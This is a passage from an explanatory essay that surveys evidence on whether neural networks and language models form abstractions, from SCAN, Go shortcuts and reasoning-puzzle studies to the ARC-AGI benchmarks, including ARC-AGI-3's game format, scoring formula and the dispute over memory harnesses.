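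When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Even a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest. They then trained networks on commands that took up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that took more. One of these, "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", takes 25 actions, although every word in it was familiar from training. The best average score was 20.8%. Giving that network the correct length of each answer raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

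Another test was closer to learning a new verb. In training, the networks saw "jump" only by itself, but saw other verbs in every kind of command, such as "walk twice". A person who knew what "jump" and "walk twice" meant would understand "jump twice" immediately. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the networks did very poorly on such commands.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The networks' failure is also somewhat understandable, because if "jump" has only appeared alone, the data fit a language in which it cannot be combined with "twice". In a later test, the networks had already learned "jump", "around" and "right" from many other commands and only had to combine them. They generalised considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. By 2025 several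 methods had reached nearly perfect scores on SCAN. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many of them needed extra training data or drastic changes to the network that nobody had shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that, with suitable practice, a standard network could recombine parts about as well as people. In each training episode they gave it a new made-up language and a few examples from which to work out the rules. For example, if "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "dax fep" means red, red, red, then "wif fep" should mean green, green, green. The network could not succeed by memorising what "fep" meant, because the meaning changed between episodes.

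Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained the network again and confirmed its high score. It got 95.2% of 2,000 new commands right. They also found that 178 of the benchmark's 200 test languages only attached different words to a combination of rule types that had occurred in training.

Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as commands grew from two words to eight, all lengths included in training, and was 16.3% at nine words. The network's oddest failure was on simpler rules, whose output contains just one copy of their inputs. It scored zero on these, though it applied rules with two to eight copies correctly more than 93% of the time. In training, every rule's output had contained at least two copies ("fep" produces three). The network could also solve both halves of a two-rule problem but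 fail when it had to apply one rule to the result of the other.

This is strong evidence that the network learned to fit new words into familiar kinds of rules rather than to follow rules in general. Doubling the network's width added only about two points to its benchmark score, so it was not simply too small. But it was trained only on toy languages, so the result is weaker evidence about a model trained on much of the internet.

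*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested language models with rules for invented languages. The tests separated what a rule meant from what would merely look plausible in that language, and the models' answers moved towards the meaning in all three groups. The paper concludes only that superficial pattern matching cannot explain all of the models' output. It adds that models might form abstractions without making full use of them.

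### Shortcuts in pictures and games

A network that recognises cows by the grass around them has learned what Robert Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet chose the shape 22% of the time and the texture otherwise.

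In ordinary photographs, elephant skin is almost always on an elephant, so texture is a good clue. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on pictures with misleading textures, it chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The earlier preference for texture had therefore come from the training data, not from an inability to detect shapes. In 2023, a far larger Google network reached 87%, most of the way to the human figure.

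In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a much stranger shortcut in Go when they trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any person. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. In its most successful attack, it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

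Beginners at Go learn that a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. KataGo had apparently learned this rule in a form that did not extend to groups that form a ring. Such positions almost never come up between strong players, and people fall into unfamiliar traps too. But a person who lost this way a few times would work out what was happening, whereas KataGo's developers had to add examples to its training. In 2024 researchers tried three kinds of defence. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

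### Altered questions for language models

Language models made similar mistakes with facts and sums. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers called this the reversal curse. It also affected real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

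*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) goes a little too far in taking this as a sign that models store associations and not logical relationships. A model can easily reverse the sentence if it appears in the prompt, so it can follow the logic. The failure comes from how training stores the fact, and people have a mild version of the same trouble when they try to say the alphabet backwards. Developers have since reduced the effect by also training on text in reverse order.

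Arithmetic in an unfamiliar base comes closer to a test of reasoning. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 is 100, not 89. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. They checked separately that it understood the base, for example by asking which number came next. Most people would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9. GPT-4 still did far better than guessing, so it had learned something about addition that was not tied to base 10. This test of whether a model knows the rule is now out of date. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, point out that current models can easily write code for repetitive tasks such as decimal and binary arithmetic.

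In 2024 researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic problems into templates that can be filled with new names and numbers. Changing only the names and numbers usually lowered a model's accuracy by a few points. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

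A model that subtracts the small kiwis has probably learned that every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. Many schoolchildren learn the same thing, but the study did not test any children. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 points, far less than the worst-affected models, so longer reasoning seemed to reduce the problem without eliminating it.

### Where long puzzles break down

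Several of the same researchers then tested whether reasoning models had learned to reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With two disks, the player moves the small one to the spare peg, the large one to its destination, and then the small one on top of it. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

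Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks and began to fail at eight. The other models failed in the same way, each at its own level of difficulty. Near that level they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

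*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving impossible versions of another puzzle. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They also replied that models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

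Critics also suspected that the models were running out of space to write their answers. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move with eight disks came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before space became a problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. It solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings, but one pair can ferry the others over in turn. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a version that has very few solutions. The number of moves alone therefore does not determine how hard a puzzle is for a model.

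Raju and Netrapalli offer the most interesting alternative to a collapse of reasoning. They propose that tiny errors build up as a model works through a long series of similar symbols, until one is large enough to produce a wrong symbol. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, it reduces to:

accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

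Here *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, the formula gives these results:

| Length of task | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

The noise rate is the same in every row, so accuracy can collapse without any change in how the model works. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted closely in most cases but failed completely in one.

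The explanation accounts for the puzzling result about the solution method, though a good fit does not prove it right. If a model already knows the method but slips while carrying it out, telling it the method again will not help. A steady rate of slips explains less well why Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened regardless of the model's size, and an extended-thinking mode removed the effect.

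If slips are the problem, checking each step should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks this way, which takes just over a million moves. The system divided the work into single moves and had repeated runs of a language model vote on each one. This shows the models could carry out the method reliably with enough checking, but not that they could have invented it.

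*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested recent models on a task that no model can have seen. A hidden formula consists of many random terms. A term counts if its switch is on and certain other bits are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms count. The model receives the terms found so far and a new batch of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. For example, if the known terms would produce 1 and the output is also 1, the missing term did not count. Checking every line of the batch this way reveals which bits the missing term depends on.

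As the number of known terms grew, the models' chance of finding the next one fell sharply, and small models failed earlier than leading ones. The drop did not occur when the models could write and run a program.

Shojaee and colleagues had excluded programs from their study. They compared a model that uses one to a student who wants to use software on an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and is testing whether the student understands. The objection is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, since textbooks print the program. It is less convincing for Koplow's formulas, because to write a program that works on any of them, a model has to state the rule in general form, which is close to what abstraction means. Models do fail without code, but the failure looks more like unreliable execution than ignorance of the rule.

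### Right answers from the wrong rule

Accuracy can also overstate a model's ability. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rule behind the change as well as the answer.

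In one puzzle, the rule is to output the colour in the middle. The models received the grids as numbers that each stood for a colour. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occur least often, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This rule fit all the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which numbers happened to stand for which colours.

OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles in this setting, slightly more than people's 73%. About 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The pattern reversed when the models received pictures: o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so its accuracy understated how often it grasped the intended rule.

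A stated rule may not be the one a model used, but in over 90% of the cases that the researchers checked, the rule and the answer agreed. The comparison with people is weaker because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, and because people saw pictures while the models saw numbers. People given only numbers might look for odd numerical patterns too. Haznitrama and colleagues found some support for this with another kind of abstract puzzle. Nine people given a text version got about 44% right, whereas an earlier study had reported 81% for people who saw pictures.

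For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts and gave each one ten test grids instead of the usual three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly downloadable model they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen had known each rule either fully or not at all, it would have solved all ten for about 63% of the puzzles, compared with about 1% if its errors had fallen at random. The models seem to have grasped some rules fully and others only in part. They did worst with counting and ordering.

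The researchers also looked inside the models. Puzzles that involve recolouring produced similar representations, even when their rules and layouts were quite different, and so did puzzles that involve moving or removing things. This is direct evidence of abstraction, but the models grouped the puzzles by what happens to the objects, and much less by the concepts the designers had in mind, such as inside and outside.

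A network can make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them, according to Vafa, Chang and colleagues in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and star's masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that described these predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance.

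They found something similar in the board game Othello, where networks learned only as much about the board as their training required. Networks that predicted legal moves almost perfectly often got the positions of the pieces wrong, but the wrong positions allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

The planetary result depends partly on how the researchers set up the network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) noticed that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which coordinates were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise during training. A network given 100 past positions then encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost exactly, while one given only the last two positions encoded Newton's force almost exactly.

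The first of these networks had learned a genuine abstraction, the one Johannes Kepler found decades before Newton, and it predicted more accurately than the second. Liu and colleagues limited the second network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, so they supplied much of the discovery themselves. They also measured what the network encoded, while Vafa and colleagues measured how a network performed on a new task. Nobody has yet shown that the improved network would pass the original test.

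### An exact algorithm inside a network

Willkomm and colleagues rank three kinds of evidence for abstraction. Benchmark scores are the weakest, tests that change the structure of the problem are better, and finding the rule itself in the network's internal calculations is best. Researchers have found such a rule in one small case.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their "clock" had 113 hours, and they trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got these sums right and nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised them. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

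The researchers then found that the network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add two numbers by adding their angles, using standard identities for sines and cosines. A sum past 113 goes past a full turn, so the answer wraps round without any special rule. The network failed when the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that used these angles, but it still worked when they removed everything else.

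Nobody programmed the method, and it is correct for every pair of numbers. This disproves the claim that training can only produce memorised examples, but it doesn't show that large models usually learn general methods. Modular addition is a small, closed problem with one rule, and the network had enough training to find it. Vafa and colleagues cite research on a language model doing ordinary arithmetic and on a network trained on Othello. Both appeared to use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that each cover some cases.

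### What a new proof shows

If a language model solves a problem that nobody had solved, it cannot have copied the solution. Koplow and colleagues cite reported solutions to open problems as a sign that language models can reason to some extent outside their training distribution. One of these is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in 2026. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, is whether the equations for flowing water and air always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. GPT-6 Astra's results on prime numbers are evidence of the same kind.

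A proof is also a hard test of pattern matching because each step has to hold in every case it covers, including the rare ones. A model whose steps looked right but were valid only 95% of the time would complete a 200-step proof without a mistake about once in 28,500 attempts. To do better, it has to find and correct its own errors or follow the rules of the subject much more closely.

Someone who doubts that networks form abstractions can answer that a proof may combine known techniques in a new order, using each much as it is used in the literature. Willkomm and colleagues drew the same distinction when their network succeeded at new pairings of familiar parts but failed at new kinds of rule. In mathematics, conceding this point seems to give up little, since most human proofs also combine known techniques. Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers also expected ordinary networks to be bad at reliably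 combining familiar parts in new ways. A proof would be better evidence that a model had formed a new concept if it contained a definition or construction that mathematicians went on to use for other problems.

New proofs by AI systems don't show whether those systems can work out a rule from a few examples, as people often must in ordinary life. Mathematics states its rules, whereas someone solving a ConceptARC puzzle has to find them. New proofs also leave open how reliable the systems are, because a proof can be checked and a system can therefore fail many times before it succeeds. Finding the right argument once in a thousand attempts could be enough to produce a historic proof, but that success rate would be far too low for choosing drug doses in a hospital. A published proof does not by itself show how many attempts came before it.

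### Failures that went away and failures that stayed

Some of the early failures were specific to early models. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 25% of the ConceptARC puzzles, and o3 solved about three times as many two years later. The largest vision networks no longer rely more on texture than on shape. Models that can use code to calculate no longer have serious difficulty with sums in an unusual number base.

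Other failures persist but now occur on harder problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed for every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, all the models were perfect up to level three, only Gemini 3 Pro managed level four, and none managed level five. Both sides would predict a sharp drop at a higher level, so results of this kind will not settle the argument.

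On the psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the best models matched or exceeded people in text but did worse with images. In one test, the player has to discover a rule for sorting cards, then notice when it changes without warning. When the cards were shown as pictures, weaker models often found the right rule but then stopped following it, or went back to one that had already failed. A missing abstraction is a poor explanation for why these models lost a rule they had already found.

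The two sides predict different things about the errors that remain. If models have learned the rules but sometimes slip in applying them, errors should increase with the length of a problem, fall sharply when the model can use code, and depend little on names, numbers or layout. This view would be hard to defend if a leading model could state a rule and write a correct program for it, but kept getting short cases wrong whenever their appearance changed. It would be even harder to defend if training on those cases fixed them but left similar ones as bad as before, as happened with KataGo.

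If models only match patterns, they should do badly on any kind of rule absent from their training, even when the problem is short. A single model would refute this if it could learn such rules from a few examples and apply them equally well to long and short problems, in words and in pictures, without code or further training. Researchers would need to be able to search the model's training data to make sure the rules were new to it.

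## Do machines learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people? The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series comes closest to such an experiment. Outsiders cannot search a commercial model's training data, so the designers write every task from scratch and keep the tasks that decide official scores secret. Chollet published the first test in 2019 with the paper that defined intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and an annual contest. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

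### Puzzles with a few examples

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. The solver works out a rule from a few examples and has to get every square of a new grid right. In this small invented puzzle, each number stands for a colour and 0 is the black background:

```
            Before     After
Example 1   2 0 0      0 0 0
            0 0 0      0 0 0
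            0 0 3      2 0 3

Example 2   0 4 0      0 0 0
            0 0 0      0 4 0
            0 1 0      0 1 0

New grid    5 0 0      ?
            5 0 6
            0 0 0
```

Coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom or land on another square. The answer therefore has an empty top row, 5 0 0 in the middle row and 5 0 6 in the bottom row.

ARC-AGI puzzles require only core knowledge, psychologists' term for ideas that people have from infancy. The designers' list includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things act with a purpose, along with simple geometry, such as inside and outside, and simple physics, such as gravity. A puzzle that depended on knowing that green means "go" would break the rules.

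ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. For example, the falling-squares puzzle would be harder if the colour of a marker determined which way the squares fall. The solver would then have to find two rules and notice that one controls the other. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

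More than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with two to ten people attempting each one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, concludes that people can solve all of the puzzles without training. The average person, however, scores about 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

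### Low scores until late 2024

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years while they improved at nearly everything else. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples.

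Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. In the foundation's 2024 contest, the best results, up to 53.5%, came from test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters using a puzzle's examples before the network answers. Reasoning models adapt by working through possibilities in text. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored only 18% on the hidden puzzles that ARC Prize used for verification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% and was more than ten times as fast.

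In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, at about $4,500 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize later noted that OpenAI released a different version from the one it tested. A year later GPT-5.2 did about as well for roughly $12 a puzzle, although much of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

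Both sides of the argument about scale can cite these results. For four years, larger models and more training text barely changed the score, and the foundation reports that models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026. But reasoning is a general method that improves with more computing power, as Sutton would have predicted.

### Refinement loops

Scores fell again with ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop repeatedly improves a program for one task, using feedback on how well the program works. In the falling-squares puzzle, a model's first program might move every coloured square to the bottom row. That works for the first example, but in the second, both coloured squares are in the same column, so the program puts them in the same place and its output doesn't match the example. The loop feeds the mismatch back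 to the model, which revises the program so that a square stops when it lands on another. The program now gets both examples right, and the loop runs it on the new grid.

The table shows ARC-AGI-2 results from late 2025. The first two come from ARC Prize, and the other two come from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
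| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq's refinement system | 54% | $30.57 |

NVARC, from a team at NVIDIA, used a model with only four billion parameters. The team generated many practice puzzles to train it, then applied test-time training. Poetiq, a start-up, built a loop around existing models instead of training its own, and beat Google's most expensive reasoning system for less than half the price. In December 2025, Poetiq reported that its system, using GPT-5.2, scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each.

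Critics objected that such a system is specific to the test. A refinement loop needs a reliable way to check each attempt. An ARC puzzle's examples provide one, but a legal brief or a business plan does not. A rule can also match every example without being the intended one, as Beger and colleagues found with the related ConceptARC puzzles. Still, people also write software by testing and correcting programs, so the method is useful well beyond puzzles.

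### Signs that models had absorbed the format

Gemini 3 Deep Think must have learned the colour code of ARC puzzles in training. The foundation found "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in the model's written reasoning, which match that code, even though the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or said which number stood for which colour.

This does not show that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles, because the public ones use the same code and developers are free to train on them. The foundation worries that a developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden ones would differ much from something in the training data. The foundation believes this has happened with both grid tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is suggestive but does not show how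 much of any score came from such practice.

The foundation connects this with a broader limit of reasoning models. It argues that they can automate a field if they know enough about it and have an exact way to check answers, while people can reason about things they know little about. By that account, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose partly because developers had turned an unfamiliar kind of task into a familiar one.

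The foundation announced the results of its final grid contest on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with the previous year's winning score of 24%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms Chen's score. Contest entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so the teams could not use the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes the success of one top-ranked entry to many complementary choices.

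### Games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions do not help.

The foundation designed its games to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning. A game might show a small white square, a red patch and a wall with a red gate. The player presses a key and the square moves up, so that key probably means "up". The player steers the square onto the red patch, and the square turns red. It can now pass through the gate, and the level ends. The next level has two patches and two gates, so the player has to plan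 which colour to pick up first.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers use the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity to check that games are different enough. Two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The designers also run up to a million random moves to confirm that nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

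The 25 public games are for demonstration only. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and determine the contest results. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind, because the foundation had concluded that hidden puzzles resembling public ones no longer offer much protection.

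The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game is within some people's ability. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

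### Scoring actions against people

The score depends on how many actions an AI takes as well as how far it gets. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle person as the human baseline. (With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two.) The level score is:

level score = [ min(1.15, human actions / AI actions) ]²

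An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 0.25, and an unfinished level scores zero. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The table shows the calculation for an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
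| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 45 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 6.17. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 41% for the game. A second cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels that the AI finished, here 10/15 or 67%. The final score is the average over all games. (The foundation's explanation says that a level can earn at most 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after applying the cap, which allows 132%. With a maximum of 115%, this game would score 39%.)

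Squaring makes moderate scores look worse than they are. A player who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The formula doesn't count an AI's thinking between moves, however long it takes. In official tests, the foundation stops an AI that exceeds five times the human number of actions on a level, mainly to limit costs.

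### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%, so these models failed even most tutorials. Much simpler programs did better in a 2025 trial contest. The winner, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and then explored widely, scored 12.58%, though on only three hidden games.

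In May the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. It blamed the low scores on three systematic errors in the models' reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, roughly four times the previous record.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory. Faisal gives newer results from December, shown here beside Astra's.

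| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The test is saturated when models use their developers' memory features. With the standard harness, the models' scores still differ by more than 30 points, so it is now more useful for comparing them, whether or not it is the fairer measure of what they can do.

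### Whether memory belongs to the system

In the standard harness, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. The model's reply, including any notes it writes, carries over to the next turn, but its hidden reasoning does not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that losing the reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol look much less capable than it was. After each move, the model lost the thinking behind it and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which left room for at most about 42 screens of 4,096 squares each.

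OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from turn to turn and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the foundation takes official scores from the hidden games, which are harder, so the comparison probably favoured OpenAI.

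Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with these features, but only 62.7% without them, even at maximum effort. The gain was most surprising at the lowest setting, labelled "none", where the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to keep at that setting, which suggests that summarising the history produced much of the gain.

Other teams changed far more than the memory. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 98.98%. These scores are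 self-reported, and they are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher result. The gap between 13% and 95% is still far too large for reruns alone to explain, so Sol could do most of what these games required if someone told it how to proceed.

The foundation objects that scores achieved with such harnesses reflect the intelligence of the people who designed them. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The people tested had no tools or strategy guide, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should not need them either.

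OpenAI argues that people never use a model without its memory. It trains the model to rely on earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning. A person playing the same game would also remember why they made the last move. Chollet largely accepted this argument. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if all customers could use them and the foundation reported them with their cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company uses its own settings. The foundation now publishes both scores.

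Chollet's distinction is sound. Almost any task involves remembering one's own thoughts, so a test that deletes them measures something other than the ability to learn a new game. The standard score still measures how well a model decides what is worth writing down. Schema is harder to classify. It contains no solutions to particular games, but it supplies the strategy of building and testing a model of the world, which is one of the abilities ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure.

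The boundary also moves as models improve. The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. By September Astra was inventing a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game. When another harness let it run code, it wrote tools for a maze game, first a route finder and later programs for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

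### More efficient by one measure

With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even when they could finish the games. They now think that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so the main question is whether it understands the game at all.

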